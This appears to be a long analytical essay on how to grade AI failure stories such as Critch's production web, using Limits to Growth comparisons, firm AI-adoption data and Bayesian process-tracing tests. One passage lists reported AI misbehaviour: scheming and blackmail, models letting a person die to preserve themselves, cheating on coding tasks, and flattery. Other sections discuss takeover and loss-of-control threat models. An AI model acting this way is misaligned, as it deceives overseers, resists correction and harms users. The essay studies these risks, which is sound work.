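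Turner compared three of the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000, leaving out earlier years because the team had used them to calibrate the model. The "standard run" assumed that past patterns would continue. "Comprehensive technology" assumed nearly unlimited resources, heavy recycling and doubled crop yields, which delayed collapse until late in the 21st century. "Stabilized world" added social changes such as two-child families and a preference for services over goods, and it avoided collapse.

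The standard run fitted the data best. In 2000 it was within about 5% on food per person, within about 15% on industrial output per person, and about 15% off on pollution, for which Turner used carbon dioxide. The other two scenarios had less than half the observed pollution and too much food. The resource data did little to distinguish the scenarios, because estimates of how much was originally in the ground vary so widely that all three matched to some extent.

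Turner argued that the match partly validated World3, because a serious flaw in such an interconnected model would have spread and spoiled the fit elsewhere. This is a fair argument, but it has limits. His own population figures show that World3's birth and death rates were both too high, and the errors cancelled out to give nearly the right population.

A bigger problem is that thirty years of data had tested how World3 models growth but had barely tested the mechanisms that cause the collapse, because those had hardly taken effect by 2000. The model devotes 5% of industrial capital to extracting resources until nearly half of them are gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the resources are left. By Turner's estimates, between 76% and 91% remained in 2000. Pollution was two to three times its 1970 level, and World3 does not cut life expectancy by a tenth until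 pollution reaches forty times that level. Turner acknowledged that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or good independent reasons to trust the model's thresholds.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, repeated the exercise with the 2004 version of World3 and data available in 2019. She added two variables, human welfare and ecological footprint, and a fourth scenario, which doubles the resources in business as usual. In the model's fourth scenario, growth lasts longer but still ends in collapse, caused by pollution instead of resource scarcity.

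| Scenario | Ending in the 2004 version | Fit in Turner | Fit in Herrington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual ("standard run") | Collapse from scarce resources | Closest | In between |
| Business as usual, double resources | Collapse from pollution | Not compared | Closest (tied) |
| Comprehensive technology | Moderate decline | Poor | Closest (tied) |
| Stabilized world | No collapse | Poor | Least close |

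The two best-fitting scenarios end differently, one in a sharp collapse and the other in a moderate decline. Herrington explains in Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that she could not separate them because, for several variables, they diverge significantly only after 2020. The likelihood ratio between them was therefore close to 1, and the data gave almost no indication of which ending lies ahead. The data counted somewhat against the stabilized world scenario, though she found that the differences between scenarios were rarely large. Both leading scenarios show growth stopping within about two decades, so people can test that claim well before they can test the collapse.

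It is not clear why the standard run is no longer the best fit. Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, notes that it still was in Turner's 2012 update, and suggests that slightly different comparison measures may explain part of the change. Herrington also used a revised model and a longer list of scenarios. A best fit is only the best of the scenarios compared, and Turner did not include the one with double resources.

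Herrington still doubts the technology scenario, because it assumes far faster innovation than the historical record supports. This is a reasonable way to choose between accounts that fit equally well, but it is a judgement about their assumptions, and the close fit of the curves doesn't support it. Likewise, if claims 1 to 4 of the production web all held, a grader could still prefer one ending to another, but she would have to argue for it from what she knew about governments and companies.

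### The dispute over unfalsifiability

Critics of AI failure stories often say that a warning isn't worth taking seriously if nobody can test it until the predicted disaster happens. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written by the founders of the company Mechanize, makes this case in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that current training methods will give AIs preferences very different from ours, and that such AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues write that this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, though they don't ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence.

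Yudkowsky and Soares do cite earlier systems. In an online appendix they list six cases that they think fit a theory of "alien drives":

- Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
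- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, and rare, so it fits a theory of "human drives" better.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theory that AIs have alien drives with the theory that they are easy to make nice, while Barnett and colleagues compare it with the theory that they have human drives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the six cases had a 60% chance of occurring if AIs have alien drives, 90% if they have human ones, and 15% if they are easy to make nice. The cases would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by 4 to 1, and human drives over alien ones by 3 to 2, so both sides could be right about the comparison they chose.

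Human drives might not be safe either. S.K., who reposted the essay with objections between its paragraphs, argues that if AIs have our drives, making them safe could be as hard as keeping Germans from embracing Nazism would have been. S.K. also thinks some AI behaviour really is alien, such as a GPT-4o persona that was obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit. This example is stranger than any of the six, but a fixation on spirals is very different from a preference that would lead an AI to kill everyone.

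The disagreement about the absence of plots is easier to settle. Barnett and colleagues say that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone, though they think the theory most naturally predicts such plots. S.K. answers that no known model could survive without people or take over, so an attempt would gain it nothing. If that was true of the models then available, the theory's condition for a plot was not met, and the absence of plots was weak evidence against it. This answer would not apply to later models that could succeed or mistakenly think they could. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, because if the theory predicts plots, their absence counts against it.

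A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued more generally that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader added that when researchers provoke it earlier, people dismiss the experiment as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour is possible.

A claim can be hard to check without being false. If nobody can yet test "superintelligent AI will kill us", nobody can test "superintelligent AI will leave us alive" either, and it would be odd to count the same difficulty as evidence against both. Whether a claim can be tested also depends on which rival claim it is compared with. Someone might say that a house fire will spread and kill the dog. If a neighbour expects the fire to go out, the first few minutes can test their disagreement. If the neighbour agrees that the fire will spread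 but thinks the dog will survive, those minutes test neither person's prediction about the dog.

These replies show that a lack of evidence so far does not refute the theory, but they do not supply any evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares are nonetheless very confident, calling the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however it was trained. They argue partly that nobody can predict what training will produce, which supports caution more easily than near-certainty about the result. Barnett and colleagues are right to ask what else the theory can predict, given how sure its proponents are of the ending. But they have not shown that the ending is wrong, and their own confidence that AI will become safe through trial and error has to meet the same standard.

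Barnett and colleagues' best evidence for trial and error is that language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became much easier to control as OpenAI released them, saw problems and fixed them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this stops working when an AI becomes strong enough to kill everyone, because the methods then have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees, since Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can see problems and correct them. S.K. counters with AI 2027, in which a company also improves its models step by step but misses the growing danger because its researchers cannot read the models' reasoning. The scenario is fiction, so it shows how the middle stage could fail to help but not how likely that is.

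If there is such a middle stage, some late-stage claims become partly testable much sooner. In the production web, for example, a government might try to close one highly automated company years before the web could run without outsiders. If the government failed because too many people depended on the company, that would be early evidence for claim 11. An easy closure would count modestly against it.

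## Judging whether a mechanism is at work apart from its outcome

Competitive pressure to automate could be reshaping companies now even if no production web ever forms. People could also lose control of the economy for reasons unrelated to that pressure. A grader therefore judges the mechanism (claim 3 on her list) separately from the outcome (claims 11 and 12).

### What counts as a mechanism

In one of the most cited definitions, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) describe a mechanism in *Thinking about Mechanisms* as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is how one nerve cell signals to another. The first cell releases molecules, which cross a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical charge. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing,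 crossing and binding are the activities.

Machamer and colleagues draw a mechanism as A → B → C. Each arrow stands for an activity that produces the next stage, and if nobody can say what the activity is, the explanation has a gap at that point. Claim 3 looks like this when a grader draws it the same way:

some firms let software make most of their decisions → they work faster or more cheaply → they win customers from slower firms → the slower firms automate or shrink

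Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* covers the first arrow by describing the most automated companies as having faster turnaround and more inventive negotiation. For the next arrow, he writes only that the other companies "begin to fall behind". The grader has to fill in how being slower loses those companies customers, and this may be the weakest part of the chain because many customers don't care how quickly their supplier negotiates.

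Machamer and colleagues also require a mechanism to work in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. They were writing about molecular biology and neurobiology and left open whether their account fits societies. *Problems with causal mechanisms* (2012) treats this requirement as a serious difficulty because it implies that a mechanism, once triggered, leads more or less inevitably to its result. But companies and governments can see what is happening to them and react.

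The social theorist Jon Elster's *A plea for mechanisms* (1998) describes mechanisms as common, easily recognised causal patterns whose triggers are generally unknown or whose consequences are indeterminate. "They allow us to explain but not to predict," he writes. He borrows an example from the psychiatrist George Vaillant, who thought that for every child who becomes an alcoholic in response to an alcoholic home, another may respond to the same home by avoiding drink. Copying one's parents and rejecting their example are both real mechanisms. Nobody can say beforehand which one will affect a particular child, but afterwards we may suspect we know why the child turned out that way.

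*Mechanistic explanation in social contexts* (Persson, 2012) gives two reasons why a mechanism's result may be unpredictable. Sometimes we don't know which causal chain will start, as when an animal that notices a predator may run or ignore it. In other cases, two opposed chains start together and we don't know which will prevail. For example, swimming lessons make people better swimmers but also more confident, so they may raise or lower a swimmer's risk.

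The production web could be unpredictable in both ways. A company whose rival automates may rush to automate too, or may carry on as before because its customers are loyal. Automation may also speed a company up while causing mistakes that drive customers away.

Persson finds Elster's definition of a mechanism flawed because it depends on our ignorance. Suppose researchers learn enough about one group of swimmers to predict how lessons will affect them. The result is no longer indeterminate, so by Elster's definition there is no longer a mechanism. There is no general law to use instead, because the finding may hold only for that group, so the researchers can apparently explain less after learning more. Persson also cites a study in which a model that attributes inflation to the money supply matched consumer prices in Sri Lanka but failed badly in South Korea.

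For scoring, it makes sense to keep the entities, activities and arrows but drop the requirement that the result usually follows. The grader should also record where she saw the mechanism working, since it may not work the same way elsewhere.

### When mechanism and outcome come apart

A working mechanism without its outcome is the easiest combination to misread. If someone bails out a leaking boat as fast as water comes in, the boat stays afloat, but a passenger who infers that there is no leak won't expect it to sink when the bailing stops. Bailing is a counterforce: it prevents the outcome without stopping the mechanism. In the production web, the counterforce might be a law that requires people to approve large contracts. Companies would still be under pressure to automate, and repealing the law would let them act on it. The other possibility is that the outcome needs more time. In that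 case the later links should be making progress, whereas a counterforce holds them at some identifiable point.

The outcome can also occur without the mechanism. If Critch's flash war killed everyone, he would have been right about extinction but wrong about the production web, because commercial competition plays no part in that war. Reducing the pressure between companies would not have helped. Inferring the mechanism from the outcome is a common error on a smaller scale too. Companies that use AI might grow faster than others even if AI contributes nothing to their growth, because well-run companies grow quickly and also buy new software early.

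If both the mechanism and the outcome are present, the grader still has to show that the mechanism produced the outcome. For example, companies might automate under competitive pressure in the same decade that a government hands its powers to software, and people might lose control because of the government's decision, not the companies' automation.

If both are absent, the story has lost ground, provided that the mechanism had a chance to operate.

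### Five grades for a mechanism

A yes-or-no verdict would put a single anecdote and a national experiment in the same category. This scale separates them:

| Grade | Evidence it needs | What that would be for claim 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No sign | A search in the places where the parts should be, which finds none | No firm lets software make many of its decisions |
| 1. Parts exist | Separate evidence for the entities and some of the activities | Some firms automate heavily, or firms gain sales by using AI |
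| 2. Works in isolated cases | At least one case with evidence for every arrow | A firm loses customers to a rival because automation made the rival faster or cheaper, and then automates or shrinks |
| 3. Works across a sector | Representative data on an industry that compare similar firms | Firms that automated little lose market share to similar firms that automated heavily |
| 4. Shown to cause the next step | An experiment, or an accident of law or timing that works like one | Firms automate further because their rivals did, until many are mostly automated |

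A company's announcement that AI has transformed its business justifies grade 1 at most, since it describes the firm that automated but not the one that lost out. From grade 3 upwards, the grader should name the industry, because policy research cited by Critch finds that competitive dynamics are likely to differ between industries. The same research finds that companies have sometimes competed to raise standards.

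Grade 4 matters because Critch describes the pressure as a control loop. If slower companies lose customers and then close, or settle for a smaller market, automation gives an advantage but the loop does not lead the other companies to automate.

### Do firms that do not automate fall behind?

A grader can't judge claim 3 until claim 2 holds, meaning that the software has spread through nearly every industry. That is still some way off. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of American businesses were using AI between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. But a grader can already grade the mechanism.

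The Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It had asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about any business function, so a chart that joins the two series may show growth that comes partly from the wording. The share also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. By August, use ranged from about a fifth of the smallest employers to over a third of the largest, according to figures charted in Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* (2026).

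None of this shows whether the other firms are falling behind. Companies might buy AI because their rivals are beating them, because it is cheap, or because their directors read about it. Critch's claim also concerns companies that heavily automate their decisions, whereas 57% of the adopters in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* use AI in three or fewer business functions. If every company adopted AI, there would be no non-adopters left to fall behind, so the best time to test the claim is while many companies still haven't adopted it.

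*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June, which also asked about profits. Among respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. While 80% of respondents said AI made them personally more productive, only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit (EBIT) to it, about the same as the year before.

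Flat profits are compatible with claim 3. If competing firms all use AI to cut their costs, they may pass the savings on to customers and earn no more than before, while a firm that refuses to use AI loses its customers. To test the claim, the grader needs to know what happened to the firms that refused, but the survey did not follow them.

Tinkoff and colleagues also identify "high performers", the 6% of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. The companies that changed most therefore seem to have gained most, but this is limited support for Critch because the gains are respondents' own estimates, and people who have just reorganised a company around AI have strong reasons to estimate generously.

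The mechanism should appear first in software, which also has better data. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. Among developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved batches of changes to code) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and finished releases by 30%.

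Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and launch the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for reviewers. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights (the weights are invented, and their own model has several stages), the formula is

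output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. If code rises by 180% and review stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%.

This is a good example of a counterforce because it has a name and a measured size, though it may weaken. Quartz (2026) points out that code written today may ship weeks or months later, and that autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use.

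For claim 3, the study's larger limitation is that it compares developers with earlier developers, who were not competing with them. It can show that AI users produce more, but not that anyone lost work as a result. Its most relevant data on lost work come from four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps grew but people used them no more in their first three months than they had used earlier new apps. So there is no sign yet that an influx of AI-assisted newcomers is taking users from established products.

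### The comparison that would settle it

The crudest test compares firms that use AI with firms that don't. The National Center for the Middle Market reports average annual growth of 12.9% at mid-sized firms that use AI and 5.8% at those that don't. We would expect this gap if claim 3 were true, but also if fast-growing firms had more money to spend on software.

Comparing the same firms before and after adoption deals with some of this. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) used the dates when firms installed AI products and found that adopters then increased their patenting relative to non-adopters. However, patents don't measure market share, and firms may install AI just as they begin an ambitious period of research. Babina (2026) also argues, in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, that datasets that capture different things can lead to different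 conclusions. In McKinsey's survey, for instance, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, several times the share of firms using it in the Census data.

Random assignment removes the problem of better firms adopting first. In a recent field experiment, researchers told some of 515 high-growth startups how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Compared with the rest, these startups found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. This is the best evidence so far for the early part of the chain. But the researchers assigned information, not automation, startups are unusual companies, and higher revenue for one group doesn't show that the other group lost anything.

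To settle the claim, researchers would have to vary how many of a firm's competitors automate. They could randomly assign towns to two groups, give management software to most building firms in one group and to few in the other, and then compare the firms that weren't given it. If those firms lose more sales where more of their rivals have the software, automation by rivals is hurting them. If they also start buying the software, automation by some firms is leading others to automate, which completes the loop. None of the comparisons described here has this design.

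Claim 3 therefore gets grade 1. The parts of the mechanism exist, and experiments support the step from using AI to winning customers. Grade 2 would require one well-documented company that lost business because its rival had automated, and then automated or shrank in response. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. The similarity is superficial, because the sellers lost business to their own customers rather than to a rival, and automating their own management wouldn't necessarily have prevented this.

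### Why a hit rate is not a probability

Suppose that claims 1 to 4 eventually all come true. The story then has four hits out of twelve, and a reader could easily take this to mean a one-in-three chance that the rest will follow. To see what the chance really is, the grader needs a probability for each link. If every claim has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have come true, then

chance of the whole story at the start = 0.8¹² ≈ 0.07

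chance after the first four claims = 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

The four successes have more than doubled the probability, but it is still about half the hit rate. If each link had a probability of 95%, the probability after the same four successes would be 66%, twice the hit rate.

The calculation assumes that the later links keep their 80% whatever happens to the earlier ones. That would be right for coin tosses, but a common mechanism may drive several links, and then each success says something about the next. Say the grader thinks it equally likely that competitive pressure is strong, which gives every claim a 95% chance, or weak, which gives every claim 65%. The average for a single claim is still 80%. Four successes in a row have a probability of 0.81 if the pressure is strong and 0.18 if it is weak, so her confidence that it is strong rises from 50% to 82%. The chance of the remaining eight claims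 becomes

0.82 × 0.95⁸ + 0.18 × 0.65⁸ ≈ 0.55

This is probably too generous. She can learn little from competition between companies about whether a court will find harm or a government can close a factory. If she applies the lesson only to the economic claims, 5 to 7, and leaves claims 8 to 12 at 80%, she gets 25%. The same four successes can support 17%, 25% or 55%, depending on how much she thinks the links have in common.

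The mechanism's grade helps her choose. If claims 1, 2 and 4 came true while claim 3 stayed at grade 1, companies might have automated because the software was cheap, and she would have little reason to raise the later links. Grade 4 evidence for claim 3 would justify a larger increase, at least for claims 5 to 7.

These figures are the chance of the story as Critch tells it. The chance that people lose control by some route must be at least as high, because it includes the production web and every other route. People often judge the more detailed story to be likelier. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union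 would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, since every case of both events is also a case of the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction effect. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine. A failure story supplies such a reason at every step, so a reader may find the twelve-claim production web more believable than the bare statement that people will lose control of the economy. A simple precaution is to estimate the probability of the ending before rereading the story, and then make sure that the estimate for the full story is no higher.

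### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

Sometimes a warning fails to come true because people listened to it. In *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, the science fiction writer David Brin suggests that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* helped prevent the society it describes by making millions of readers determined to resist Big Brother. He gives *Silent Spring* and *Dr. Strangelove* as other possible cases. Brin observes that cameras have become smaller, cheaper and more common than Orwell imagined without having the totalitarian effect he feared, perhaps because forewarned people made sure that cameras were also pointed at the authorities.

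In the terms used here, Brin says that part of the mechanism is present and that public suspicion of authority is the counterforce. He admits that whether such works made a difference "can never be proved". This makes grading difficult, because anyone can say the same of any warning that didn't come true. A defender of the production web story could explain every year without a production web by saying that Critch had alerted people in time.

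The grader should accept this defence only if the defender names the counterforce and shows its effect. The warning about the ozone layer passes. In 1974 chemists argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer. The counterforce was a 1987 treaty in which governments agreed to restrict these gases. Measurements show its effect, as concentrations of the main ones later levelled off and began to fall. Chlorine still destroys ozone over Antarctica every spring, so the mechanism was real. Orwell's warning doesn't pass on Brin's evidence. Brin names a counterforce, suspicion of authority, but doesn't show its effect by comparing societies that read the book with similar ones that did not.

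A defender of Critch's production web story might point to a law that requires human approval of large contracts. She would have to show that companies under the law automated less than similar companies elsewhere. If she can, the grader records a mechanism held back by a counterforce; otherwise, the years without the predicted failure count against the story as usual. Whether Critch's post inspired the law matters only for judging his influence.

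Even a successful defence could count against the story. If one country's approval law worked for decades and its economy kept pace, the production web would have been easier to stop than Critch claimed in version 1c. A broad international agreement that slowed automation would fit his account much better, since it would reduce competitive pressure everywhere.

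## Choosing indicators that separate the story from its rivals

A likelihood ratio compares the story with a rival account, so the grader has to know what the rival accounts predict before she chooses what to measure.

### Three rival accounts

The account in which AI remains a tool is closest to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in charge. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates methods such as language models from products such as AI code editors, and places early adoption and adaptation later still. He stresses the big gap between models and products, which makes test scores a poor guide to how soon companies will change. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of the essay's claims,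 including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first giving it the right aims.

For the production web, the important difference is who makes the decisions. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, software may prepare a company's contracts, but a person approves the large ones and can switch the software off.

In the older stories of AI takeover, a single system becomes powerful enough to seize control quickly. Trouble starts with one developer's most capable system, and construction firms and power companies could still have human managers on the day it happens. Critch thought this less likely than failure through competition. In the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he gave at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power. He gave at least 10% to a scenario in which two or more cultures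 each give up control of their technology, some time this century, until everybody dies. (The 10% covers many stories besides the production web, so it can't serve as the missing probability in a Brier score.)

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower loss of human influence that requires neither a sudden leap in AI nor hostile systems. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises how this happens in three areas. Companies stop needing people as workers and decision-makers, AI-generated content changes how culture develops, and AI comes to run governments that are effective but no longer democratic.

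The economic part overlaps with the production web, but it doesn't require a group of companies that can run without outsiders. Its prediction about consumers can also differ. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which people who lose their jobs to AI can't afford basic necessities, whereas in Critch's version 1a, goods stay cheap until late in the story.

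The two accounts overlap, so both could be true. The political scientist David Collier points out in a 2019 note to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. But the odds in Bayes' rule compare accounts that cannot both be right. The grader therefore has to narrow the rival account so that it covers only gradual disempowerment without a self-sufficient group of companies.

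Jedlička's main complaint about the gradual accounts is that they show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. All the feedback in them makes matters worse, whereas people have often steered or resisted new technologies. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The complaint also applies to the production web, where calls for a shutdown come too late to matter. A grader should write down how much resistance each account allows, because otherwise a wave of strikes and bans would count against none of them.

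### The four tests of process tracing

Political scientists often have to explain a single event they can't repeat. In process tracing, they look for evidence, such as a memo or the order of events, that they would expect under one explanation but not another. Collier describes four kinds of test, building on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett.

He illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies of a blow to the head. Fitzroy Simpson had been lurking around the stable, which is a straw in the wind because it points slightly towards him but proves nothing. Being near the stable that night is a hoop test, because whoever took the horse must have been nearby. The test rules out any suspect who was elsewhere, but it doesn't show which of the remaining suspects is guilty.

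Straker had lamed some nearby sheep by practising on them the cut he planned to make on the horse. Their lameness is a smoking gun for his plan, although he could have had the same plan without practising. A doubly decisive test, such as the account of a reliable witness to the theft, confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

In their strict form, the tests are defined by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation. Bennett notes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) that they draw only informally on Bayesian logic. Fairfield and Charman (2017) make that logic explicit in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, treating a probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information. In these terms, a hoop test looks for an observation that is nearly certain if the story is right, and a smoking gun test looks for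 one that is very unlikely if the rival is right.

The table compares the production web with the tool account, using invented probabilities. Each is the chance of making the observation within a period the grader sets beforehand.

| Test | Observation | Chance if the story is right | Chance if the tool account is right | Ratio if passed | Ratio if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Most large firms use AI | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
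| Hoop | Many large firms let software place routine orders without approval | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| Smoking gun | Mostly automated firms trade with each other at twice the expected rate | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | Decades after most firms automate, a group of them runs without outside input | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 0.05 |

The last column compares the chances of not making the observation, which for the hoop test are 0.05 and 0.40.

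Say she starts with a 20% probability for the production web. Passing the hoop test raises it to 28%, and failing lowers it to 3%. The smoking-gun trade would raise it to 79% if it appeared, but its absence lowers it only to 15%. News that most large firms use AI, which is the kind she will see most often, raises it only to 20.5%.

### How much depends on the grader's judgement

Graders have to estimate these probabilities. Suppose a second grader thinks that software will probably place routine orders even if AI remains a tool, so she raises the chance of that observation under the tool account from 0.6 to 0.8. Passing the hoop test then gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and failing gives 0.25. If she instead leaves the tool account at 0.6 and raises the chance under the story from 0.95 to 0.99, the ratio for passing hardly changes, but the ratio for failing drops from 0.125 to 0.025.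 Failure then counts five times as heavily against the story, only because she thinks the story requires the observation slightly more strictly.

The smoking gun's ratio is sensitive to a different number, the chance of the trade under the tool account. If that chance is 10% instead of 2%, the ratio drops from 15 to 3, and at 1% it doubles to 30. The strength of the best evidence therefore depends on a guess about how often something unusual would happen for another reason. She should publish the ratio for both the lowest and highest chances she finds believable.

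*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a researcher with twelve pieces of evidence about why an authoritarian leader came to power. Nine favour her explanation, including a secret memo, and three favour a rival. She judges the memo 50 times as likely under her explanation as under the rival, and every other piece 5 times as likely under the explanation it favours. Together, the twelve pieces favour her explanation by 156,250 to 1. A colleague who uses 2 for the memo and 1.5 for the rest gets about 15 to 1 from the same evidence.

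López and colleagues prefer to count the pieces of evidence on each side. They take the researcher's explanation to mean that more than half of all the evidence she could have found favours it, and the rival explanation to mean that at least half favours the rival. If she finds twelve pieces and nine favour her explanation, that result is about 21 times as likely under her explanation as under the rival, or 2.7 times as likely under the assumption most favourable to the rival.

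Counting pieces of evidence removes some of the guesswork, but it would be a poor way to score the production web, because reports of AI adoption are plentiful and each would count as much as an audit of trade between automated firms. Counting can also undervalue one strong piece of evidence. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) describes a related test that may fail to reject the rival even when a smoking gun counts as two ordinary pieces. López and colleagues let a researcher give a piece more weight, but she must then judge its strength, which brings back some of the guesswork.

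### Indicators with a common cause

When indicators are linked, as Kurzweil's two statements about roads were, the grader can't simply multiply their separate ratios. Suppose one indicator is that construction firms let software place their orders, and another is that property companies do the same. The grader gives each indicator a 40% chance under the production web and a 10% chance under the tool account, for a ratio of 4. Multiplying the two ratios gives 16, which would raise her probability for the production web from 20% to 80%.

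But the same supplier may have started selling cheap ordering software to both industries. Once construction firms have adopted it, property companies probably will too, whichever account is right. If the chance of the second observation, given the first, is 80% under the production web and 70% under the tool account, the second ratio is only 1.14. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4.6, which raises her probability to 53%.

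Fairfield and Charman accept that treating evidence as independent is only an approximation, though they think it reasonable in many cases. It is less reasonable here, because Critch argues that one pressure drives many companies at once. So the grader should group her indicators by what could cause them and treat the indicators in each group as linked.

### Two ways to choose indicators

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when they watch for signs of a coup or a war. *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010), by the former CIA officers Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, describes a procedure called indicator validation. The analyst writes out several scenarios and lists possible signs of each. She then rates every sign under every scenario, from highly likely to highly unlikely, and drops the signs whose ratings barely differ. She would drop "Most large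 firms use AI", for example, because it is likely under the failure story and all its rivals.

There is little direct evidence that this improves forecasts. Researchers have tested Heuer's better-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which also rates each piece of evidence against each explanation. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, found that analysts trained in it were better than untrained colleagues at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. This suggests that such a matrix may help a grader choose what to measure without helping her interpret the results.

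The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, took a more numerical approach in *Conditional Trees* (2024). An interviewer asks an expert which events in the next few years would most change how likely they think a distant outcome is, in this case AI causing human extinction by 2100. The expert estimates how likely each event is, and how likely extinction would be with and without it. Further questions branch from each answer.

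Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, produced 75 questions. By the superforecasters' estimates, the median question was about nine times as informative about extinction as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. This is encouraging, but it only measures how far people expected to change their minds. Until the outcome is known, nobody can check whether those changes would make them more accurate.

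A grader can make a simple version of the calculation herself. If her current probability is *p*, and the observation has a chance *a* under the story and *b* under its only rival, then

average change in her probability = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (difference between a and b)

If she starts at 20%, the hoop test changes her estimate by 11 percentage points on average, the smoking gun by 9 and general AI adoption by 1. The smoking gun has by far the highest ratio, but she will probably never observe it. She therefore needs some indicators that the story could fail, as well as dramatic ones that would strongly support it if they appeared.

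### What Christiano asked Critch

An observation doesn't help score a story if it fits two explanations of that story equally well. Paul Christiano raised this problem in the comments on Critch's post. If every company's software did exactly what its shareholders wanted, the companies would still automate fully, trade with each other and produce as efficiently as they could. He asked where such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

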